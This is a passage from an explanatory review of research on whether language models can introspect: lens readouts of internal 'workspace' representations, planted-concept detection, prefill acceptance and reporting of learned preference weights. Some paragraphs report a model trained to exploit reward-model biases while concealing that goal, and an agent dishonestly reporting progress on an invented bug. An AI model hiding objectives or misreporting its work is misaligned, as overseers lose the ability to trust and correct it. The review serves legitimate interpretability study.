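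Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to write. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge the tone of a text and find an answer in a passage. In the most severe version, its accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero. On school mathematics problems, it lost much less accuracy if it could write out its working. The written steps apparently held some of what the J-space would otherwise have had to hold, which fits the evidence that Olmo-3 depends on the carries it writes down.

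### A correct count without the counting

When the model says that a line has 46 characters, its report is grounded in its internal representation of the count, because the number it gives changes when researchers change that representation. But the model doesn't report how it counted or what else it used the count for.

Suppose a user asks why the model started a new line, and it replies that the line had reached 46 characters and the next word would not fit. The reply could be entirely true. To write it, the model needs a count in its J-space and ordinary knowledge of why people break lines, but not a description of how its own network compared the line's length with the available width. The number would then be grounded in the J-space count and the reason reconstructed from general knowledge, and the user could not tell that the two had different sources.

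Even the link between the two counts is uncertain. When asked, the network may copy the count it uses for line breaks into the J-space, or it may count again by another route. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not identified what brings a representation into the J-space. One could test whether the count is copied by altering it outside the J-space and checking whether the line break and the reported number both shift. If only the line break shifted, the reported number would come from a separate computation, even though the two counts usually agree.

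### What follows for 36 + 59

The same division may explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of addition. The model may be able to report the numbers 36, 59 and 95 but not how it computed the third from the first two. This is an inference from Gurnee and colleagues' other results, which come from later models, and they did not test the addition account itself.

The best support comes from the sum of 4 and 17, where the result was in the J-space but the addition took place elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to the weights that determine what addition features like those in the earlier study respond to and what they contribute. One feature for sums ending in 95 responded both to numbers that end in 5 and to numbers whose last two digits are near 95. "Ends in 5" covers a hundred of the thousand tokens from 000 to 999, so no single lens direction represents it, and the same is true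 of "somewhere near 92". If Claude's intermediate steps have this form, they are unlikely to be in the J-space, and the model would have to describe a method it had learned from text instead.

The word "doubled" names an operation, so reportable representations may not be limited to values. An operation may be reportable if it has a short name and later layers use it as a separate item. Carrying also has a short name, so researchers could look for "carry" in the lens while a model adds and again while it explains the sum. If the word appeared only during the explanation, that would be further evidence that the model reconstructed its account.

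In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache write that people can observe their own thinking mainly when it consists of slow, successive steps, and often invent explanations for the rest. They suspect that the J-space has a similar limit and cite Claude's account of addition as an example, but note that the evidence is not yet sufficient. They overstate the mismatch when they say the account has little to do with how Claude reached the result, since Claude did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit.

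A value in the J-space may also be harder to report after the fact. In Opus 4.5, the value 21 ranked first in the lens only at a late layer, so a later explanation has few layers left in which to use it, and the last of those are used to choose the next word. The model could also work out 21 again from the prompt, so a correct mention of it is weak evidence that the model is reporting the earlier value.

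Changing an intermediate step before asking the model for its account would be more informative. Researchers could replace 42 with 63, let the model answer 70, then undo the change and ask for the steps. The model would mention 63 if its account drew on the computation that produced 70, whereas reconstructing the steps from the prompt would give 42, which is hard to reconcile with that answer.

### Reportable content that stays unreported

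A model can also leave something that is in its J-space out of its reply. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of goals, such as better animal welfare and cheap food. They then started its reply with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the lens, much more so than in the same model before it was trained as an assistant. In 88% of cases, the model still went on to argue for the rejected option.

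The researchers also examined the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models and to keep quiet about it. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens output at the start of the model's replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden goal, or for the trained model when the researchers used the logit lens instead. When a model's account leaves something out, the lens may therefore help show whether the model was trained to omit it or lacked access to it.

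Finding a concept in the J-space is evidence that the model could have mentioned it, but if the concept isn't found there, the model may lack access to it or the lens may have missed it.

### How much the lens misses

The lens covers only concepts that have a one-token name. It shows "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Reading and swapping were both much less successful in tests with longer words. The researchers built a variant for about 12,700 common words by averaging the activations just before each word was due. With it, they could replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven and change the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. This swap had failed with the original lens, which used only the first tokens of the two names, even though the model had a representation that could affect its answer.

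Small numbers were particularly hard to swap. In one experiment, the researchers swapped a country, month, animal or number and asked the model for various facts about it. Swapping countries produced the matching answer in 42 of 48 cases, but swapping number words at normal strength produced it in none of 48. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or that it may represent them in a form that does not line up with the directions for the number words. Only the first explanation would support the inference about addition. The results for 21 and 42 show that some numbers can be swapped successfully, but they do not show how the model represents 6 and 9.

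Another objection is that the lens was bound to find influential directions, because the researchers selected directions for their influence. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, whose response appears in the same collection, apply this objection to the claim that the J-space is a *global workspace*. The term comes from a theory of consciousness that Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop. In this theory, many specialised processes in the brain work unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can access. Butlin and colleagues accept that models have a privileged set of representations that the models can report and use in reasoning. They are less sure that these form a unified system, because different representations might become accessible through separate mechanisms. They also remain highly uncertain whether models have any experiences,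 a question on which the paper itself takes no position.

When the question is whether self-reports are accurate, the weaker claim is enough to explain why some contents are reportable. But if a single system makes content reportable, success with countries is also some evidence that numbers or motives are reportable. Researchers can't generalise this way if there are several mechanisms, and would have to test each kind of content separately. The uneven results of the swaps suggest that they should do so anyway.

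Selection does not explain why the Spanish swap changed what the model said about the passage but left its Spanish intact. A training experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 is further evidence that selection cannot explain everything. Gurnee and colleagues inserted questions into records of the model's work, asking which principles it should consider, and trained it only on good answers to them. They then tested it without such questions, in situations where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. On a scale from 0 to 1, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed lens directions related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22, while the same removal did not change the untrained model's score. The training had therefore changed the model's behavior even without the questions, and this change depended largely on the J-space.

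The researchers call tasks that work without the J-space "automatic", but they cannot yet predict which tasks these will be. They suggest defining automatic processing in language models as processing that does not need the J-space, which would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition. One experiment shows how hard it is to predict which tasks need the J-space. A sentence about croissants and the Louvre implied France without naming it. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different one.

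Nanda is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives partial access to it. Nanda is less convinced of the detailed claims about this memory's properties, which may not hold in other models. Anthropic released code for the method and helped set up a public demonstration on open models, so outsiders can check the claims. Nanda also distinguishes tools that find variables from tools that find algorithms, and puts the lens firmly in the first group, so it should not be expected to reveal much about how a model computes its variables. If the lens does not show a procedure, that is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot report one.

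A procedure is also hard to express as a list of words. An account of a computation has to describe what the model did to what, but the lens may show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they relate. Gurnee and colleagues built on their variant for longer words by training a further model to describe activations in short phrases. When Haiku 4.5 was given code that removed entries from a dictionary while looping through it, this tool described the resulting activations as "delete keys while iterating". That phrase expresses a relation, but it describes the code and not how the model found the bug.

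## Whether models notice a concept planted in their activations

When a model says in conversation that it is thinking about the sea, nobody can check whether the claim reflects its activations or only resembles what people in the training text say about their thoughts. Researchers can get around this by planting the concept in the model's activations. They then know what the model should report, and in which runs it should report nothing. Lindsey (2026) did this with nine Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Anthropic first published the study online in October 2025, and the most capable models in it were Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

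### Planting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey calls the method *concept injection*. It starts with a vector that represents a concept. Lindsey obtained one for bread much as Gurnee and colleagues later did for their swaps, by taking the activations at one layer after "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w} h_w.$$

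The subtraction removes what all such requests have in common and leaves what is specific to bread. In a new conversation, Lindsey added the vector to the residual stream at the same layer,

$$h'_t = h_t + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}},$$

where $t$ is the token position and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The addition began just before the question and continued through the reply.

Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Control trials used the same text without an injection, so no one could tell from the prompt alone which trials contained a planted concept.

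A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. With 50 randomly chosen words, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials, none of the released models claimed to detect anything.

The condition about order matters because a model can also notice a planted concept by reading its own words. With "amphitheaters" planted in a late layer, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote the word where it made no sense, and only then reported an injected thought, which any reader could have inferred from the misplaced word. In another failure, with "ocean" planted, the model denied detecting a thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When a concept was planted at high strength,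 the model often wrote about it instead of answering the question.

Naming a planted concept is less impressive than answering "yes" when asked whether there is one. A vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, just as swapping soccer for rugby in the J-space made Claude Sonnet 4.5 name rugby, but nothing about bread favours the word "yes". Lindsey checked whether planted concepts make the model say "yes" in general by asking unrelated questions whose answer is "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. The model might also have claimed a detection because that let it talk about bread. Lindsey therefore invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and it still detected the planted concept in 18% of 50 trials.

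The model did much worse when Lindsey only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up. Planting a concept raised the share of replies that answered yes from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept itself.

Even when a model correctly identifies a planted concept, most of its reply may be invented. Opus 4.1 described one concept as "overly intense" and said that another felt as if someone had turned on a light in a dark room. The experiment can confirm that a concept was present and which one it was, but not that these descriptions are accurate.

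### A word put in the model's mouth

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* includes an experiment on whether the ability to notice planted concepts has any use in ordinary settings, where researchers rarely plant them. Users who access a model through its programming interface can write the beginning of its reply, which developers call a *prefill*. Lindsey showed models a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled the answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether they had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models typically called it an accident.

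A model could reach this verdict by rereading the conversation and judging that "bread" was an unlikely answer. It could also check the word against its activations at earlier positions, which partly record what it had been about to say. To tell these explanations apart, Lindsey planted the concept of bread in the activations before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as its own. Rereading cannot explain this change, because the text was the same.

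Planting the concept of bread after the prefilled word did not have a similar effect, so the model was not just responding to the presence of bread in its activations. The effect was largest slightly more than halfway through the network, and planting at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect in this experiment. Lindsey concludes that models use several mechanisms for different reports about themselves. Other models also accepted prefilled words more often after the matching concept had been planted, but the effect was weaker than in Opus 4 and 4.1.

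### From a planted concept to the word "yes"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how a planted concept leads Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to report detecting it. The researchers planted 500 concepts, and the model detected 39% of them on average, with no false positives.

They first tested whether some concept vectors simply push the model towards answering "yes". If that push came from a single direction $d$, planting a vector $v$ would change the score for "yes" in proportion to $v \cdot d$. Planting $-v$ would change it by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the model could detect at most one of the two. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts and planted the difference between the two concepts in both directions. The model detected both in 23.3% of the pairs, so a single direction can explain only part of the pattern.

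The researchers found that the model's default answer is "no". A set of features, which they call gates, promotes this answer and is most active when nothing has been planted. The gates weaken as a planted vector gets stronger, whichever way it points. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal values in runs with a planted concept, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the weakened values into runs without a planted concept, that change alone made the model falsely claim to detect an injected thought in up to 25.1% of them.

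Earlier layers contain hundreds of thousands of features that weaken the gates. Each responds to change in a particular direction, and some are specific to a topic, such as geological terms when the concept is granite. Resetting these features roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. The circuit therefore combines many small signs that something is out of place, without having to identify what it is.

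Gemma's base version claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not the researchers had planted one. To find which later stage of training changes this, the researchers tested successive versions of OLMo-3.1-32B. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, did not enable it to distinguish trials with a planted thought from trials without one. It could do so only after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers.

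The researchers then trained their own copies of OLMo and compared the rate of detection with the rate of false claims. After DPO, detection exceeded false claims by 14.4 percentage points, without any training to examine activations. After training on only the better answers from the same kind of data, false claims exceeded detection by 13.5 points. The topics of the data made little difference. Preference training seems to make the model reliably answer "no" by default, and a planted concept can then change that answer.

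Models may have more of this ability than they show by default. Earlier work had found a direction in the activations that leads models to refuse harmful requests. When researchers removed that direction and planted concepts at a lower strength, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector on 8,000 examples of correct reports and added it to the network in every run. For 100 concepts that were not in the training data, detection rose by about 75 percentage points with no false claims. The vector was the same whether or not a concept was planted, so the rest of the network must already have been able to distinguish the two cases.

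### Detecting that something is there, and guessing what

Lindsey's measure combines detection and naming. Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) measured them separately, using 821 concepts and two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of planted concepts, depending on the layer, but never named more than 13.9% correctly. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. The other wrong guesses were unrelated in meaning to the planted concept and tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things.

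Timing also suggests that detection and naming are separate. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its reply and its correct ones later, up to 43 words in. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped adding the vector at the end of the prompt, the detection rate hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often. They conclude that the model detects an anomaly and then guesses its content, helped by the vector's continuing effect on its words. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who invent explanations for their behaviour.

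Their controls also show how easily planted vectors can produce false reports. When they asked Qwen whether a different model had received an injected thought, at many layers it answered "yes" as often as when they asked about Qwen itself. At one of the better layers, it said it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and 16.3% of its coherent answers agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer, it still answered "yes" more often about its own injected thoughts than to any of these other questions. But a false-positive rate of zero in runs without a planted vector does not rule out this problem, because the vector itself can bias the model toward "yes".

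According to Zou and colleagues' summary, Hahami and colleagues (2025) found that part of the models' apparent success on yes-or-no questions came from a general shift towards answering "yes", but the models still succeeded on harder versions with ten sentences. A bias towards "yes" therefore doesn't explain all of their success, though the result shows partial introspection at best.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found more evidence that models retain the content of a planted concept. They planted each concept as a vector in the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, and removed the vector before asking about it. After that, the concept could affect the model's answers only through attention to the activations stored for earlier tokens. When they asked the model to pick the planted concept from a shuffled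 list of nine, the answer read from its activations at layer 62 of 64 was correct in 99.9% of cases for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread".

They measured the overall success as mutual information, which is how much the model's choice reduces uncertainty about the planted concept. With nine equally likely concepts, perfect choices would give

$$\log_2 9 \approx 3.17 \text{ bits}.$$

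The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the vector's effects persist, not that the model recognises them as effects on itself. For example, a lingering representation of death would make "death" look like the right item on a list. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and in their results the best prompts for naming the concept were not the best for detecting it.

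### How much depends on the prompt

With a plain description of the set-up, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without a planted concept and 0.3% with one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added an explanation of how a transformer can draw on its earlier activations, followed by the abstract of Lindsey's study. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with a planted concept but only 0.8% without one, so the added text evidently did more than make the model likelier to say "yes" regardless of whether a concept was planted.

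Even without it, the signal was present in the intermediate layers. Using the logit lens, the researchers found that in runs with a planted concept, the probability of "yes" rose from about layer 48, peaked around layers 58 to 62, and fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw similar suppression in their larger models. Training that discourages models from claiming inner states might cause this suppression, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test that explanation. It would fit the effect of removing the refusal direction in Gemma.

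Models do not need accurate information about introspection to do well on this task. The researchers also asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", without describing any mechanism. Accuracy on this question, averaged over runs with and without a planted concept, was 68%, and it rose to 84% when they added meaningless filler text of the same length as the explanation. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanation lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A question about salience is easier to answer without any self-knowledge, because a planted concept is more prominent in the activations.

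These results make a single detection rate hard to interpret. A low rate may reflect a prompt that triggers denial, and a high rate may reflect a question that the planted concept answers directly. Planting a concept shifted answers to unrelated factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, which helped rule out a general bias. But the shift reached 25.8 points on questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

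### Planted concepts and suggestive prompts

Singh and colleagues argue that such experiments can't distinguish a model that notices its activations were altered from one that notices only that its current state is unusual. In Lindsey's design, both conditions hold in exactly the same trials, so the two models would get the same score. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which nothing is planted but the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and must bring it up at every opportunity.

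Given only two possible answers, Gemma 3 27B chose "injected thought" in 10.9% of trials with a planted concept and 48.5% of trials with a suggestive prompt. This comparison is a little unfair because a suggestive prompt about sushi does affect the model's processing, and "injected thought" was the only answer that indicated any influence. Singh and colleagues therefore also tested the models with three possible answers: a planted thought, a manipulated prompt or neither. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's answers with one of the two wordings they tried.

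| What the researchers did | Answer: neither | Answer: planted thought | Answer: manipulated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Planted a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Used a suggestive prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model clearly noticed planted concepts, but it attributed them to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. It may be slightly able to tell the two apart. When it reported any influence, it chose "planted thought" 52% of the time after an injection and 38% after a suggestive prompt. But the results varied widely between concepts, and with the other wording the model was near chance.

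Singh and colleagues tried planting the concept in layers throughout Llama and got the most accurate answers with the second layer, so planting it later would not have improved the result. Activations in the second layer are still close to the input words, which is one possible reason for the confusion. Lindsey's best layer, by contrast, was two thirds of the way through Claude. Lindsey also found that Claude models could copy a sentence correctly while naming a different concept planted on the same tokens. The models could therefore distinguish the text from the planted concept, but Lindsey did not ask them where an influence had come from.

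### Does noticing an anomaly count as introspection?

Singh and colleagues set a stricter condition, that a model must represent something about its own states. Better detection scores could not show that a model meets this condition, which requires a *second-order representation*, a state that represents another of the model's states as such. For example, a second-order representation would be about the fact that the model is representing bread, rather than about bread itself. Lindsey lists a similar criterion for introspection and says the experiments provide only indirect evidence for it.

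Accurate reports are not enough to show that a model represents anything about itself. Suppose that planting a concept makes the activation vector longer, and that the network has a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the length exceeds a threshold. The reports would be accurate, and they would be grounded because changing the activations would change the reports. But the rule need not represent anything about the model, just as a metal strip can bend in the heat without representing the temperature.

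Singh and colleagues suggest that better evidence would show that a state representing "my processing is abnormal" responds to several kinds of abnormality, and that the model also uses it for other purposes, such as hedging or rechecking an answer. Researchers should also be able to separate the supposed content from a simpler cue, for example by making the activation vector longer without planting a concept. Singh and colleagues add that a system could represent its own state without identifying what caused it, so failing to identify the source of an influence does not rule out a second-order representation.

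Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, argue that anomaly detection can also be introspection. They count noticing a change as introspective access if the report depends on the change, the change affects the answer through processes inside the network, and the report is not a direct translation of the change into words. They designed their September 2026 experiment so that a bias towards answering "yes" could not produce the right label. They planted a concept at one of ten labelled positions in a fixed text, or at none, and the model had to give the label of the position or answer "none".

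Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B was right in 44% of trials with a planted concept, Qwen3-4B in 54% and Gemma-3-12B in 66%, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions. When Zou and colleagues wrote the concept's name into the text instead of planting it, the models rarely picked that position, so an odd word in the text was not enough to prompt that answer. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama answered "none" in only 13% of the trials where that was correct.

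The researchers also found two groups of attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers influences whether the model reports a position at all, and a later group of one or two heads influences which position it reports. When the researchers made the later heads attend to a different position, the model most often reported that position instead. When they combined the first group's output from a run with one position and the second group's output from a run with another, the model usually reported the position from the second group's run.

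*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found no attention head that mattered much in Gemma 3 27B, which relied mainly on its MLPs. The tasks probably explain the difference. To name a position, a model has to use attention to move information from that position to the end of the prompt. If researchers also plant the concept at the last token, as Lindsey did, the information is already there.

The two-group circuit does more than apply a single threshold, since the model has separate information about whether something changed and where. But ten threshold devices, one for each position, could behave the same way. On the evidence so far, models have limited access to their own activations. Whether this counts as introspection depends on whether introspection requires a second-order representation, which no experiment here demonstrates.

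### Ferrara's null result

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reports that open models cannot tell when someone has altered their computation. Ferrara gave eight models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, questions from standard benchmarks and changed the models' activations at layer 16 as they processed each question. The models then had to say whether anything had changed. Ferrara matched each of these runs with a sham run that left the activations unchanged.

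The main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a run with a change gets a higher detection score than a sham run, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(g_{\text{change}} > g_{\text{sham}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(g_{\text{change}} = g_{\text{sham}}).$$

Here $g$ is the score for how strongly a reply claims a change. Perfect detection gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5, as does answering "yes" every time. If the replies are a plain "yes" or "no", and the model says "yes" in a share $H$ of runs with a change and a share $F$ of sham runs, the formula reduces to

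$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(H - F).$$

A model that detects 20% of planted concepts and makes no false claims, as Opus 4.1 did, would score 0.60. Ferrara found a score of 0.5007, meaning the models said "yes" only 0.14 percentage points more often after a real change. That figure comes from 11,216 pairs of runs with two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In the test of all eight, which used just 508 pairs, the models also showed no ability to tell the runs apart. Many replies were unusable, and scoring them differently would have lowered the estimate by far more than the 0.0007 by which it exceeded chance.

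A probe on the same activations was still 95.8% accurate in Qwen and 75.0% accurate in Mistral at detecting whether Ferrara had altered them. Probes on later layers made no errors on 48 test examples. Some of this information also reached Qwen's output. In every usable reply, Qwen said that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence was lower when the activations had been altered, and it separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

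Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen to report one type of change. The trained copy answered correctly in all 100 test runs with a change and all 100 sham runs, so an insensitive test does not explain the other models' poor results. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports similar success by Rivera and Africa, whose trained models detected up to 95.5% of planted concepts they had not seen in training and named 71.2%. Ferrara's result shows that a model can learn to make these reports, but not whether training taught it to use information it already had or built a new detector for this one task.

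Model size alone cannot explain the difference between Ferrara's result and Lindsey's. Qwen3-4B located planted concepts in Zou and colleagues' experiment, while the much larger Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported one in Singh and colleagues' experiment. Qwen2.5-72B did detect planted concepts when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used longer prompts, so prompt wording explains part of the disagreement.

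The kind of change probably matters more. Ferrara zeroed, rescaled, replaced or added noise to activations, but did not plant a recognisable concept. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 rarely noticed random vectors either. Even at four times the usual strength, it noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, models scored below chance at finding the position when the researchers used random directions of the same size as the concept vectors. Ferrara's finding is therefore compatible with the successes, but it limits what they show. Without special training, models sometimes notice a meaningful concept that does not belong, but there is little sign that they notice damage to their computation in general.

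### From noticing a concept to describing a procedure

Being able to notice a planted concept would not have helped Claude 3.5 Haiku explain how it added 36 and 59. In Gemma, the report depends on signs that something is out of place. An estimate near 92 and a feature for sums that end in 5 are normal when Claude adds these numbers, so a detector of this kind would find nothing. To explain its addition, Claude would also have to say which quantities it combined and how, whereas a model can report a planted concept in one word.

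The prefill experiment comes closer to ordinary self-explanation, because the model has to judge something it apparently did. When Opus 4.1 said it had meant the word "bread", that claim was based on its earlier activations. But in the same reply it invented a reason why bread had come to mind, when the word was there only because Lindsey had planted it.

The design with ten positions could be adapted to test whether a model has access to its own procedure. While a model adds, researchers could disturb either the size estimate or the last-digit path, weakly enough that the answer is still 95, and ask which one they had disturbed. The text would contain no clue, and knowing how people add would not help. A model that chose correctly would have some access to the parts of its method, but it would still have to describe how they work together.

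## Reporting preference weights learned from examples

To explain how it chose between two flats, a model would have to put a number on how much size, noise, light and price each counted. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini could give such numbers with some accuracy for preferences they had learned only from examples.

### Random preferences for a hundred characters

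Plunkett and colleagues made up 100 kinds of decision, each for a different character, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. The options always differed in five measurable attributes. For each character, the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. They then trained the models on 5,000 choices that followed these weights, but the weights never appeared in the training data. In a new conversation, the researchers asked how heavily the model had weighted each attribute, on the same scale.

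Atkinson and colleagues later used the same design and wrote the value of an option $x$ as

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,\frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the option's figure for attribute $i$, $a_i^{\min}$ and $a_i^{\max}$ are the minimum and maximum of that attribute's range, and $p_i$ is the weight the character gives it. The fraction puts every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, so decibels and dollars can be added together. The character picks the option with the higher value.

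One of their characters, Gregor Samsa from Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, is choosing a washing machine. The table works through one such choice with invented numbers.

| Attribute and range | Weight | Machine A | Machine B | Adds to A | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 40–80 dB | 40 | 50 | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| Price, $400–1,200 | −20 | 600 | 1,000 | −5 | −15 |
| Capacity, 4–12 kg | −100 | 10 | 6 | −75 | −25 |
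| Spin speed, 800–1,600 rpm | 70 | 1,400 | 1,200 | 52.5 | 35 |
| Cycle length, 30–130 min | 10 | 80 | 50 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | | | | −12.5 | 27 |

Gregor takes machine B, although it is louder, smaller and more expensive and spins more slowly. Most people would take A, so a model that relied on common sense would get both this choice and Gregor's weights wrong. Nothing the model has read about washing machines or Kafka can help, because the weights are random. The model also can't work out the weights by looking back at its earlier choices, because the new conversation doesn't include them.

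The researchers can do exactly that. They show the model many pairs of options and fit weights $w_i$ to its choices with

$$\Pr(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i w_i d_i}}.$$

Here $d_i$ is how far A exceeds B on attribute $i$, as a share of that attribute's range. For capacity it is 0.5 in the example, so a negative weight makes the model less likely to choose A. The fitted weights summarise the model's choices. The network may not store or multiply these numbers, and a model that chose by recalling similar examples could produce the same weights. An accurate report of the weights therefore shows which attributes counted and how much, but not how the network combined them.

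### What GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reported

Even Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the literature. The weights fitted to the models' choices correlated with the random targets at 0.84 and 0.87, so training had largely worked. The weights the models reported correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

Training had not worked perfectly, so the trained models' choices might still have partly reflected common-sense preferences, which a model could have guessed. To check for this, the researchers asked the original models, without the training, for the preference weights. Their answers correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

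Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on accurate reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best results they cite for people. The training reports contained no information about the weights tested, so the training must have helped the models use something they had already learned from the choices. At least part of the original error was therefore a failure to report available information.

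The improvement carried over to 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is the most useful result in practice, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge. These weights were not random, so a model can use the same common sense to choose for Jean Valjean and to say what he cares about. Training may partly have taught the models to turn that common sense into better numbers. Asking a second model to guess the weights would show how much of the accuracy an outsider could match.

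The researchers' summary, also titled *Self-interpretability* (2025), reports similar results from later experiments without characters, in which the models learned how to make their own choices. The researchers have not tested whether the training helps with processes other than weighing attributes.

### Accurate choices before accurate reports

GPT-4o's weights are not public, so outsiders cannot examine how it produces its reports. Atkinson and colleagues, who include Plunkett, repeated the experiment with open Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They left the original networks unchanged and trained *adapters*, small additions to the weights. Where a layer used to compute $Wx$, it now computes

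$$(W + BA)\,x,$$

and training adjusts only the narrow matrices $A$ and $B$. This keeps what the model has learned about the characters separate from everything else, and researchers can remove it one layer at a time.

The paper uses "faithfulness" for the correlation between the reported weights and the weights fitted to the choices. This measure is narrower than a match between an account and a mechanism, and it is also lenient. Suppose a model reported Gregor's weights, in the order of the table, as 70, 40, 0, 85 and 55. These are the true weights halved and raised by 50, so the correlation is 1, even though the reported weights wrongly imply that Gregor likes high prices.

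All the models learned to choose well, with a correlation of about 0.9 between their fitted weights and the targets. Before training, every model except the smallest reported its weights better than chance, probably because common sense shaped both its choices and its reports. Training on random preferences broke this agreement between choices and reports, and only the 32-billion-parameter model began to recover it.

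The researchers then tried 15 combinations of training settings for that model. With the best one, the correlation after 1,000 training steps was 0.82 for choices but only about 0.25 for reports. After 3,000 steps, it was 0.92 for choices and 0.83 for reports. Between those steps, the model trained only on more choices, and it had never seen an example of a report. However, the researchers had selected these settings partly for the quality of the reports at step 2,000. This run shows that training on choices alone can produce accurate reports, but not that it usually does.

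The late jump in report scores may be peculiar to Qwen3, since it did not appear in experiments with Google's Gemma-4 models. Their report scores either rose along with their choice scores or stayed low. Some adapters for the 31-billion-parameter version scored at least 0.9 on choices and 0.8 on reports. All the other adapters that chose well, including every one for the smaller version, scored 0.3 or less on reports.

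The Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with clearly negative scores for their reports. This is stranger than a score near zero, which we should expect if the reports contained no information about the random weights. A negative correlation means that the reports did contain information about the weights, but with the direction reversed. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation.

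When the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter model reason in writing before it answered, the early slump in its reports disappeared. Writing may have let the model use preferences stored too late in the network for an immediate report, because a written word enters the next forward pass at the first layer. But the model may also have reasoned from common sense about both its choices and its reports, which would make them agree without any knowledge of the trained weights. They checked this in only one run.

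### Where the preferences are stored

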